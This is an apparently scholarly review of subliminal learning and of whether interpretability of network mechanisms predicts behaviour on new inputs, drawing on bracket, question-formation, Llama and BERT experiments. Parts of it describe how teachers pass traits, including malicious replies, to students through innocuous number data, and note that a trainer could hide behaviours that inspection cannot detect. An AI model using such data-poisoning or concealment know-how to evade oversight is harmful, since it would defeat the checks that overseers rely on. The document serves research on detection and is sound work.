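In two explanations from 2025, the signal is carried by particular tokens, the words, pieces of words or numbers that a language model processes. Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are *entangled*. A model's output layer has far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so a change that makes "owl" more likely may also make a number such as 087 more likely, and the reverse. But Schrodi and colleagues found that preferences still transferred without the entangled tokens. They traced the effect to *divergence tokens*, which occur at the points in a list where teachers with different favorites would choose different numbers. According to Nief and colleagues, leaving these tokens out of the student's loss eliminates the transfer. This is good evidence of where the signal is, but it doesn't explain how a few digits give the student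 a preference for owls.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, study how the signal builds up. For a reply r to a request p, they define the *preference gap*

G = log P(r | owl prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt, p),

where the average covers several neutral system prompts. If a list is 20% more likely under the owl prompt than under a single neutral prompt, its gap is log 1.2, or about 0.18. A teacher with the owl prompt produces lists whose gap is positive on average, since the expected gap is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences. Fine-tuning on these lists makes the student, without the prompt, gradually behave more as if it had the prompt.

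The correlation between gap and drift was 0.05 to 0.27 across individual examples in one training step, and 0.77 to 0.85 across ten groups of examples over 200 steps. Liu and colleagues conclude that small effects accumulate, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because averaging within groups removes much of the noise. Better evidence comes from an intervention in which they added a penalty for drifting in the direction of the trait, and the rate of malicious replies fell from 29.55% to 6.45%.

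### Is the trait a steering vector?

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that this drift takes the form of a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to shift its behavior. They computed a vector for each teacher by averaging the difference between its activations with and without the trait's system prompt, and one for each student from the change that fine-tuning made to its activations. During training, the student's vector became closely aligned with the teacher's.

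Interventions suggest that these vectors help cause the transfer. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its lists prevented nearly all the transfer, even with the system prompt still in place. Adding the vector to a model without the system prompt produced lists that transmitted the trait. Resetting the student's activations along its own vector removed more than half of its new preference. The account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the better a vector worked when added directly to Qwen, the more the student acquired the preference (a correlation of 0.75). Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer at all.

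Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector doesn't account for the whole effect. They also found the effect in language models only with LoRA and an *adaptive optimizer* such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. With plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates and masked the weak signal along the vector. They mention that another team got the effect with plain gradient descent after tuning the settings, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, so it doesn't explain why the effect in these models is large under one training method and undetectable under another.

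Hadley and Gultepe dispute part of this account. In their experiments, students imitated a steering vector if the teacher was steered with one, but not if it was given a system prompt instead. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, but with different vectors. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the shift in activations that the system prompt produced. A student might learn that shift without its activations resembling a general "cat" vector. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on lists from a prompted teacher, which is harder to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' results.

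### Why numbers carry it

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the connection between a teacher's trait and the lists of numbers it writes is accidental, a product of random structure in the weights that teacher and student share. The connection would be meaningful if, for example, a cat-loving teacher wrote more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. To test their view, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should blur meaningful associations but create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. This supports their view, although noise might also make a model's preferences easier to change by any kind of fine-tuning. An accidental connection would explain why a different base model can't learn the trait from the same lists.

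Li and colleagues offer a more mathematical account based on a *kernel*, a table of how a training step on one input changes the outputs for another. In the digit experiment, the change in the student's outputs on a digit image includes a term like the sum of squares in the theorem, which favors the teacher's task at every step. They argue that the other terms, which come from changing derivatives and from the teacher's other training images, behave like noise and average out over many steps. They assume this rather than prove it, but measurements on the digit network fit the assumption. The student's steps were noisy, and they mostly improved its digit answers if it shared the teacher's starting weights but had almost no effect on them if it didn't.

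Their account also predicts that varied, unstructured inputs transmit traits more strongly, because they affect more of the network. Noise images did work better than images of real digits. In Qwen, a preference for cats reached 90.8% through random numbers, 63.1% through gibberish and 34.3% through answers to medical questions.

### Shared origins and equivalence

In the digit experiment, training the student to match the teacher on noise images also made its answers on handwritten digits similar to the teacher's, because the two networks had started from the same weights. Nobody could have discovered this by comparing the outputs the student was trained on. Even comparing the two students with three weights on every possible input before training would not have distinguished them.

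A model's origin can therefore be evidence about its behavior on untested inputs. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations should examine the origins of models and training data as well as behavior. This evidence is far from conclusive. Qwen students shared their teachers' starting weights and still came to favor elephants less, and a preference for wolves could vanish when the system prompt changed. A different origin doesn't guarantee safety either, since Liu and colleagues cite a study in which traits passed between model families through filtered records of agents' actions. Students of a teacher with a known fault need testing for that fault, even if they learned only from numbers the teacher generated.

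## The argument that mechanism settles behavior on new inputs

A network's origin is only indirect evidence about its answers to untested inputs. Its mechanism looks like better evidence, because the mechanism produces those answers. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that when equally good networks generalize differently, it is because their internal algorithms and representations differ. The paper concludes that anyone who cares how a network will behave in new contexts has to study its internal structure as well as its test results, but notes that the connection between structure and generalization still needs a mathematical account.

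In a simplified form, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A network's weights and its input determine its output.
2. So the network's complete mechanism determines its output for every input, including inputs nobody has tried.
3. Interpretability researchers describe the mechanisms of networks.
4. So their descriptions predict how networks will behave on new inputs.

### Predicting an output by computing it

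The first two steps are true, apart from small differences between chips and the random choice of words in many language models. But the complete mechanism is the network's design plus the full list of its weights, and getting an output from these means running the network. The list also doesn't show which inputs are worth trying. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote Sumio Watanabe, who developed a mathematical theory of how such models learn. He warns that a weight in these models has no unique role, so even checking the weights can't show whether a model has learned what its designer intended.

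A useful description of a network, such as "this network computes equal count", is shorter than the weights and covers many inputs at once. For a small enough network, one can prove from the weights that such a description is correct. The weights of the equal-count network give 1 − |S|, which for a string of brackets is positive only when S is 0. This proves the description for all 16 strings without running the network on any of them. The argument from mechanism works here because the description follows from all the weights. Nobody can yet derive a description of a large network in this way.

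### A description checked on some inputs

The argument also uses "mechanism" in two senses. In the second step the word means everything in the network, but in the third it means what researchers have described, usually a simplified model that they have checked on some domain D. Their description predicts behavior on new inputs only if it also holds outside D, which is the point in dispute.

A small example shows how a description can pass every test on D and still fail elsewhere. Write x₁ to x₄ for the four brackets, and add one unit to the equal-count network:

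d = relu(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3)

output = 1 − relu(S) − relu(−S) − 2d.

The new unit is 1 for the string `))((` and 0 for the other 15. The network therefore accepts every equal-count string except `))((`, for which its output is −1. Suppose a researcher studies it using only the 12 strings on which equal count and nested agree, and proposes that it computes 1 − |S|. The proposal matches the network's output on all 12 strings. It also matches the result of every interchange intervention between two of them, because d is 0 in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing. The proposal is an accurate causal account of the network on those 12 strings, but it predicts the wrong output for `))((`.

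The observer's riddle therefore applies to hypotheses about the mechanism as well as those about the outputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model translates English into Spanish and must choose a masculine or feminine article for "the doctor". In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine article. "It detects doctors" and "it detects men" fit the neuron equally well on these data, but they lead to different predictions for a female doctor. Only the first would mean that the model is biased. The paper also cites a real case in which a feature associated with refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

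The philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation makes this result less surprising. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) calls a generalization *invariant* if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on its variables. The range of changes over which it holds is its *domain of invariance*. The ideal gas law, for instance, describes how the pressure in a sealed container would change if someone heated it. The law explains the pressure even though it fails for a gas cold enough to turn into liquid. By contrast, the generalization "all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes" would stay true through many changes elsewhere in the world, but it would be false if someone put a penny in the pocket, because the penny wouldn't turn into a dime.

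Interventions can therefore distinguish a causal relationship from an accidental one, but they don't show how far the causal relationship holds beyond the conditions in which someone intervened. Woodward designed his account for sciences such as biology and economics, where generalizations have exceptions. On his view, a description can be an explanation within one domain and false outside it.

### The extrapolator's circle

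Biologists and economists face a similar problem when they extrapolate a causal finding from one population to another. Suppose a substance X causes a disease Y in rats by way of an intermediate change Z. Whether it does the same in humans seems to depend on whether humans have the same mechanism. But as Khosrowi points out in *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019), someone who has learned that X causes Z in humans, and that Z causes Y, already knows that X causes Y in humans and didn't need the rat study. Justifying the extrapolation thus seems to require the knowledge it was supposed to provide, a problem the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

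Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*, which compares the two mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ. The most useful stages to compare are late ones that every effect has to pass through, since earlier differences don't matter if the effect reaches those stages anyway. His main example, which Trott describes in detail in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, is aflatoxins, a group of mold toxins that cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Exposed people had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes it too. Researchers found that the first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species, but in the second phase mice broke the toxin down very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Rats were therefore the better guide to humans, and researchers could establish this without deliberately exposing people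 to the toxin.

Khosrowi accepts that this may work for *attributive* extrapolation, which looks for the cause of something that has already happened, such as illness in people exposed to aflatoxins. *Predictive* extrapolation concerns an intervention that the target population has never experienced. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they would do so in another where nobody has ever had them. The nets help only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Statistics from the new region can't settle which would happen, because the mechanism has never operated there and so has left no traces in the data.

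Predicting a network's behavior on new inputs is predictive extrapolation in this sense. In the bracket example, the unit d is like the bed nets, because it is 0 on all 12 strings and we cannot learn what it does from activations on those strings. A network also has a late stage, its last layer, that every effect must pass through, but finding out what reaches that layer on a new input requires running the network on that input.

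Knowing more about mechanisms doesn't necessarily solve the problem of extrapolation. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) warn in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* that in medicine such knowledge is often incomplete and doesn't always apply outside the tightly controlled laboratory conditions where researchers gained it.

### Emeralds and weights

A good reply is that networks differ from emeralds. Looking harder at the green emeralds already examined won't show whether the unexamined ones are green or blue. But a network's weights already contain whatever will produce its answers to new inputs, including parts that have never been active. Researchers can inspect those parts before they do anything, whereas Khosrowi's government could not inspect how people would use nets they had never owned.

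In the bracket example, the unit d is active only if −x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ is greater than 3. Since each input is +1 or −1, this happens only for `))((`. A reader can discover this exceptional string by inspecting the weights, without running the network on it or having thought of it beforehand. This avoids the extrapolator's circle, because the evidence about the new input comes from the weights and not from the network's answer.

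More generally, one can write a network's output f(x) as a description h(x) plus a remainder r(x):

f(x) = h(x) + r(x).

If the description is exact on D, the remainder is zero there. To extend the description to a larger domain, one has to limit the size of the remainder on that domain. For a single unit with weights wᵢ and constant b, this is easy. If every input lies between −1 and 1, the unit's value before relu is at most

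|w₁| + |w₂| + … + b.

For d, this limit is 4 − 3 = 1. Its outgoing weight has size 2, so the remainder can be as large as 2, which is enough to turn a correct score of 1 into −1. If the constant were −4 instead of −3, the limit would be 0, so the unit would never be active on such inputs and the description 1 − |S| would hold for all of them. Reading the weights can therefore prove that a description checked on only 12 strings holds for the whole domain.

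### Limits of inspection

This is much harder in a large network. The values that enter a late layer depend on all the earlier layers, and bounds that assume the worst case at every layer soon become too loose to rule anything out. A dormant behavior also doesn't need its own unit. Many units that are active on familiar inputs might produce it together when an unfamiliar combination occurs. Some theoretical results, based on standard cryptographic assumptions, describe how someone who controls training can hide a behavior that no efficient inspection would detect.

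Parts that are active on familiar inputs can also change their role on unfamiliar ones, which a researcher who looked only for dormant parts would miss. In the 270 bracket networks that Li and colleagues trained, a quarter of the attention heads of one type switched to favoring different brackets on unfamiliar strings.

Descriptions may not be unique either, as the thousands of explanations for one small exclusive-or network showed. This is less serious than Goodman's riddle in one respect, because the weights determine which description gives the right answer for any input. But a researcher who can't derive the answer from the weights has to choose between descriptions by testing them on D, and they may all have passed.

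Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rated four common families of methods against these standards, and none met all three. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that developers still build increasingly powerful systems without fully understanding how they will behave in unfamiliar situations. They also list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of studying mechanisms.

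### Does the description have to be true?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that predicting behavior requires a correct account of the mechanism. In the philosophy of science, *realists* hold that scientific concepts, such as quarks and gravity, refer to real things that act on the world. *Instrumentalists* hold that the aim of science is to predict what we can observe, whether or not its concepts refer to anything. A realist about networks would require a true account of the mechanism, while an instrumentalist would accept an internal sign that reliably accompanies a given behavior.

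Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side. They compare their approach to genetics studies that link red hair with a different response to painkillers. Such a link can be useful even if neither trait causes the other. In their bracket networks, one internal pattern was a sign of the nested rule even though it worked against the rule.

Woodward's barometer example shows how one thing can predict another without causing it. Falling air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm. Woodward distinguishes two ways to understand "if the reading were low, there would be a storm", which is true if the reading falls in the usual way but false if someone nails the dial at "low". In his view, a relationship explains something only if it still holds when someone sets the first variable by hand, but a person deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a prediction.

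The difference between a sign and a cause matters when people act on the sign. An engineer who wants networks to follow the nested rule might train them to show the internal pattern that usually accompanies it. If the pattern doesn't cause networks to follow the rule, this training could be useless.

A sign can also stop working when conditions change. A barometer's reading falls when someone carries it up a mountain, even though no storm is coming. People can foresee this if they know that a barometer measures air pressure, but not if they know only that low readings precede storms. This is a good argument for the realist, because knowing why a sign works helps predict where it will fail. Khosrowi similarly objects that using an easily measured sign in place of a hidden cause requires knowing that the two are connected in the same way in the new population.

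Even a sign that works equally well in two populations can support different conclusions in them. Suppose an internal pattern appears in 90% of networks that follow nested and in 20% of those that follow equal count. If half of all networks from a training procedure follow nested, a network with the pattern follows it with probability

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 82%.

If another procedure produces nested in only 10% of networks, the probability is

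0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18) = 33%.

To learn these rates, researchers have to run many networks on the new kind of input, and if they can do that, they can usually run the network in question on it too, which is the extrapolator's circle again. A sign is still useful if testing each network directly would be slow or dangerous. If nobody can produce the new inputs in advance, researchers can check the sign only on other inputs and must assume it works the same way on the new ones.

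## Experiments that predict behavior on new inputs from internals

A sign in a model's internals is worth looking for only if it predicts behavior better than something easier to obtain, such as the model's confidence in its answer or its training settings. Several experiments have made this comparison, and the most direct one uses the two bracket rules.

### The 270 bracket networks

Li and colleagues' 270 transformers had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of *weight decay*, which keeps weights small during training. They trained each combination of settings with five seeds for the starting weights and three for the order of the data. Half of the training strings were true and half were false.

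All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings with equal counts that were not nested. The share of these strings a network rejects (its *rejection rate*) shows which rule it is closer to, from 0% for the equal-count rule to 100% for the nesting rule.

Sixty-six networks rejected none of the strings and 28 rejected at least 90%, but only three rejected them all. No one-layer network learned the nested rule, and two-layer networks leaned toward it more than three-layer networks did. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks toward the nested rule and the others toward the equal-count rule. Changing only the seed for the starting weights or only the seed for the data order could move the rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points.

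Li and colleagues plotted the networks by their outputs on these strings, saw separate clusters, and concluded that networks either follow a rule or don't, with little in between. The rejection rates only partly support this. Just 53% of the networks settled at a rejection rate of at most 20% or at least 80% before training ended, and the three-layer networks varied greatly.

### The first-symbol cluster

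Eighteen networks formed a cluster that matched neither rule. They accepted unfamiliar strings whose first bracket was an opening one and rejected the rest, about 55% of the total. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. They can't have used this rule alone on familiar strings, because it accepts half of the false ones and would have been only 75% accurate.

Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule comes from a *vestigial circuit*, a part of the network that was useful early in training and is no longer needed. They think the network learned to suppress this circuit on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Two observations support the idea that the circuit is vestigial. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded parts, followed equal count. And many one-layer networks that ended up following equal count had gone through a stage with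 a rejection rate of about 55%.

However, the network may not need to suppress anything, because the answers of these 18 networks also fit the single rule "equal count, and the first bracket is an opening one". This rule was among the 16 functions that fit the training data for strings of four brackets. Checking the first bracket never changes an answer on familiar strings, since those with equal counts are all nested and therefore start with an opening bracket. But the unfamiliar test strings all have equal counts, so the first bracket decides every answer. Under either explanation, a leftover part can have no effect on the held-out test and still control the network's behavior on a new kind of input.

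### Attention as a sign of the rule

An attention head divides its attention among the positions in a string, in shares that add up to 1. Li and colleagues recorded these shares at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer, to see whether any head distinguished *violations*, positions where the running balance is below zero, from the other positions.

In `()))`, for example, the balance is 1, 0, −1, −2, so the last two positions are violations. A head that gives the four positions 5%, 15%, 45% and 35% of its attention separates the violations from the other positions, because both violations get more attention than either of the others. Li and colleagues call a head *hierarchical* if it separates the two kinds of position, with either kind getting more attention, on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both. Nested strings contain no violations, so all of these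 strings have unequal counts of opening and closing brackets. The distinction has no obvious use in a network that only counts brackets.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head, so checking for one would miss the other 32%. The 96% is weaker evidence than it seems, because few two-layer networks leaned toward equal count.

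The revised version of the paper adds a fairer test, on networks that weren't used to fit the predictors. It measures success by *AUC-ROC*, which here is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen network that follows nested than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predictor | Test networks chosen at random | Test networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
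|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the test networks were chosen at random, the training settings predicted which rule a network followed better than anything inside the network did. This comparison includes one-layer networks, which are easy to classify because they never follow the nested rule or have hierarchical heads.

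With unseen settings, the third predictor fell to about chance. This was almost inevitable, because all the networks in each test group had the same depth and weight decay, and width made no significant difference. The last column does show that attention carries information about differences due to the seed, which the training settings can't provide. The general statistics, which include the largest share of attention and the average position it falls on, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads. These statistics don't refer to violations, so predicting the rule didn't require understanding what the heads were tracking.

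### What happened when the attention was removed

Most hierarchical heads were of a type Li and colleagues call *sign-matching*. A sign-matching head attends to violations if the last position in the string is a violation, and to non-violations otherwise. A *violation-detecting* head attends to violations in either case. Every unfamiliar test string ends with a balance of zero, so its last position is not a violation, and a head that is still sign-matching on these strings attends to non-violations.

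To test whether these patterns helped produce the nested rule, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, a form of *ablation*. Networks that had violation-detecting heads on the unfamiliar strings then rejected fewer of those strings, as expected if the heads supported the rule. But networks with sign-matching heads rejected more of them. Changing one head at a time, or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern, gave similar results. So the sign-matching pattern occurred alongside the nested rule but worked against it. Li and colleagues suggest that the pattern may be a side effect of learning the nested rule, or that it may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

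However, the reversal appears when they classify heads by their behavior on the *unfamiliar* strings. When they classify heads by their behavior on familiar strings, as they did for the predictions, ablation tended to lower the rejection rate for both types. This may be partly because some sign-matching heads become violation-detecting on unfamiliar strings. The heads used for the predictions were therefore not always the heads that suppressed the rule.

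The ablation also suggests that causal tests on familiar inputs can miss effects on unfamiliar ones. It reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested the heads on familiar strings alone could have concluded that their attention hardly mattered.

### Turning statements into questions

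Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. Each had about 19 million parameters, and they differed essentially only in their seeds. For "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the right output is "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different outputs for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

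All 79 networks were perfect on familiar sentences. To predict which rule each network would favor on new sentences, Li and colleagues checked whether it had an attention head in the first three layers that puts more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine networks had such a head, and 76% of them favored the main-clause rule on new sentences. Of all the networks that favored that rule, 85% had such a head.

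These percentages imply that 45 of the 59 networks with the head favored the main-clause rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without it. Predicting each network's rule from whether it has the head would be right for 57 of the 79 networks, which is only slightly better than the 53 from predicting the main-clause rule for all of them.

The main auxiliary is always the first one in the familiar sentences, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would also qualify. This could explain why 14 networks had the head but favored the other rule. Ablating these heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads neither supported nor suppressed the rule.

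### Checking how a language model reached its answer

Li and colleagues observed networks on familiar inputs and predicted a general rule. Huang and colleagues instead examined a language model while it responded to a new input, and predicted whether its answer was correct. They didn't predict the answer itself, because their main method starts from it.

Most of their experiments used Meta's Llama 3 8B. For each of five tasks, they took a simple algorithm from earlier research and located its key variable in the model's activations. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the algorithm.

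| Task | Variable | Changes to the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Find the name that occurs only once in a sentence | whether that name comes first or second | Chinese names, new wording |
| Say whether a price is within a range | whether the price passes each limit | another currency sign, typing errors |
| Name the country a city is in | the country | another language, different example cities |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | the position of the chosen option | new option labels, a distracting extra option |
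| Follow an instruction to know nothing about Harry Potter | whether to refuse | longer passages, new wording |

These changes reduced the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. "Out-of-distribution" here means different from the prompts used to locate the variable, not from Llama's training data, which Huang and colleagues could not inspect.

*Counterfactual simulation* checks whether the model reached its answer in the usual way. For the first task it works like this:

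1. Start with the algorithm "work out whether the unrepeated name comes first or second, then output the name in that position".
2. Using familiar sentences that the model gets right, find directions in a layer's activations that hold the position. Interchange interventions along these directions should change the output as the algorithm predicts.
3. Run the model on the new sentence. Suppose it answers with the second name.
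4. Copy the activations along these directions into runs on several familiar sentences. If the new answer depended on the position variable, each of these runs should now output its own second name.
5. Use the share of runs that do so as the score.

If nine runs out of ten give the expected name, the score is 0.9, and the answer to the new sentence is probably right. The method can miss an error that the model produces through its usual mechanism. For example, if the model wrongly represents a city as being in Brazil, copying that value into other runs may make them all answer "Brazil", which would give the wrong answer a high score.

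*Value probing* uses the same directions but avoids the repeated runs. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier on familiar inputs to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second". The score for a new input is the classifier's probability for the most likely value. A score of 99% means the activations clearly encode one value, while 55% means they lie near the boundary between two. Neither method requires examples of wrong answers once the variable has been located.

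### How well the checks worked

Huang and colleagues compared their methods with two kinds of baseline. *Confidence scores* average the model's log-probabilities for the words it produced. *Correctness probes* are linear classifiers trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using activations from a location chosen without causal analysis, such as the last word of the prompt. Here, AUC-ROC is the probability that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one.

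The baselines were competitive on familiar prompts. A correctness probe at the last word reached 0.955 on the price task, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. On changed prompts, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten tests and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. It scored 0.997 with Chinese names, while the best confidence score reached 0.767, but a confidence score did better with longer Harry Potter passages (0.931 against 0.860). Value probing was usually weaker than counterfactual simulation and scored only 0.611 with Chinese names.

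The most informative test varied the size of the change. Each prompt contained two example cities from one country, followed by a question about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate. With examples from Suriname, its accuracy dropped to 72%, and the best AUC-ROC of any confidence score fell from 0.93 to 0.74. Counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93 even with the Suriname examples, where warnings were more useful because the model made more mistakes.

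The method depends on knowing a suitable algorithm. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm described how the model selects an option, but not how it solves a problem in law or algebra. The method had only a small advantage on these questions. When a distracting option was added, counterfactual simulation scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the best confidence score.

### Strategies and the loss between models

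An earlier approach compares the weights of pairs of models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) used McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT models, whose reliance on word overlap varied with the random seed.

For each pair of models, Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on familiar sentence pairs at points along the straight line between the two models' weights. Their measure, the *convexity gap*, is the height of the largest loss barrier between any two points on this line. Suppose the loss at five equally spaced points is 0.4, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The loss in the middle is 0.1 higher than at the ends of the line but 0.3 higher than at the two low points on either side, so the convexity gap is 0.3.

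They then grouped the models so that gaps were small within a group and large between groups, which produced two groups. A model's position relative to the two centers correlated much more strongly with its accuracy on the word-overlap test than did the baseline, *sharpness*, which measures how steeply the loss rises around a single model. The smaller group relied on word overlap. The larger group was more sensitive to syntax but tended to follow a different shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any complete phrase inside it. Juneja and colleagues found similar groups among models that judged whether two Quora questions were duplicates.

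During fine-tuning on the Quora task, some models near the boundary between the groups moved toward the larger group, while models near the center of either group moved closer to that center. A model's strategy on new inputs might therefore be predictable before training ends.

The evidence for the loss barrier itself is weaker, because the plain distance between two models' weights behaved similarly to the convexity gap, and the two groups also differed in accuracy on familiar sentences. The geometry only sorts the models into groups, so someone has to test a few members of a group on new sentences to learn what the group does on them.

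### When a simplified network stops matching

Researchers often simplify a network before trying to explain it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified version that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on new ones. They replaced part of the network with its simplified version and counted how often the modified and original networks made the same prediction.

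Friedman and colleagues first trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network had to predict the type of the next closing bracket, which depends on the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They then simplified the second layer's *keys* and *queries*, the lists of numbers that determine where a head attends, by keeping only the directions in which they varied most.

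With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified network often disagreed with it, so using the simplified network to predict the original's accuracy would give too low an estimate. With eight directions, the simplified network still failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly.

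A different simplification, giving all of the head's attention to the highest-scoring position, had the opposite effect. The simplified network still matched the original on new patterns, but on deeper nesting it behaved differently and was slightly more accurate than the original.

The second experiment used four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character in Java programs. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and looked only at characters that the original network predicted correctly. The worst case was a head that seemed to help copy names from earlier in the program. When the next character was part of a repeated name, the original and simplified networks agreed on 75% of Java examples, but on as few as 61% of examples in programming languages absent from training. The gap was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, and Java programs with deeper nesting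 showed no clear gap.

One explanation is that the simplification discards features that vary little on familiar inputs but matter on new ones. CKA has a similar weakness. Researchers might reduce the problem by including new kinds of input when choosing the directions, but they would need to have those inputs already.

### Causes and signs

The table compares the experiments. The one in the last row differs from the others because it tests whether a simplified network is a good substitute for the original.

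| Networks | What researchers observed | What they predicted | How the new inputs differed | Baseline without a mechanism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket transformers | attention on familiar strings | which rule the network follows | equal counts but not nested, a kind absent from training | depth, width and weight decay | AUC-ROC of 0.73 against 0.54 for unseen settings, but 0.85 against 0.95 for random test networks |
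| Question transformers | attention on familiar sentences | which auxiliary the network moves | another auxiliary before the main one | the more common rule | right for 57 of 79 networks, against 53 |
| Llama 3 8B | a causal variable during the new run | whether the answer is correct | same task, with changed wording, names or format | confidence scores and non-causal probes | average AUC-ROC 13.84% higher, best in 8 of 10 tests |
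| Fine-tuned BERT models | loss between pairs of models | reliance on word overlap | sentence pairs designed to defeat the shortcut | sharpness | stronger correlation than the baseline |
| Simplified transformers | outputs with compressed attention | the original network's outputs | new bracket patterns, deeper nesting, other programming languages | none | for one head, 75% agreement on familiar code and as little as 61% on new code |

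Only the Llama experiments clearly support causal mechanism as the predictor. The best evidence comes from comparing the same kind of correctness probe at different locations. Across the ten changed tests, the published scores average an AUC-ROC of 0.78 for probes on the causal variables and 0.71 for probes at the last word of the prompt. The whole advantage comes from three of the tasks, because in the other two, multiple-choice and Harry Potter, the variable was itself at the last word and the two probes scored almost the same.

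Even in Llama, some variables in early layers had a causal role, passing the interchange tests almost perfectly, but were poor predictors of correct answers. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. To predict correctness, a variable therefore has to belong to a stage where the model's processing can go wrong, much like the stages Steel advised comparing.

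For the question transformers and the BERT models, the experiments show only that the measured property correlates with behavior on new inputs. Removing the attention pattern had almost no effect on the question transformers, and a loss barrier describes a relation between two BERT models, not a step in how either produces an answer. The evidence from the bracket transformers is mixed, because one type of head supported the nested rule, while the other appeared alongside the rule but worked against it.

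These results are compatible because the methods test different things. Counterfactual simulation tests whether a model handled a particular input in its usual way, which requires running the model on that input. It could be used to warn a user about a doubtful answer, but not to predict before release how the model will behave on inputs nobody has tried. Researchers can use the attention signs and loss barriers to predict a network's general tendency in advance, but only after testing similar networks on the new inputs.

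Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) predicted how models' outputs would differ from their training data without examining the trained network. In *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, they studied models that plan routes through a maze. The models solved the maze, but their routes tended to be longer than those in the training data. To predict such shifts, the researchers took training routes, added the kind of small errors that such models typically make, and measured the altered routes. Their forecast concerns the overall distribution of a model's outputs, not its response to a new kind of input, but it shows that researchers may need to compare a mechanistic prediction with one based on how a whole class of models tends to fail.

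Researchers can also use a mechanism to choose which new inputs to test. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues inspected a model's attention patterns on a counting task, proposed a specific way the model could fail, and constructed a "visual illusion" to check this. Lee and colleagues similarly recommend analyzing a model's internals on familiar inputs to work out which other inputs might cause trouble, then testing the model on those before release. Internal evidence of this kind may be harder to find in large models, where Li and colleagues expect individual attention heads to have less distinct roles.
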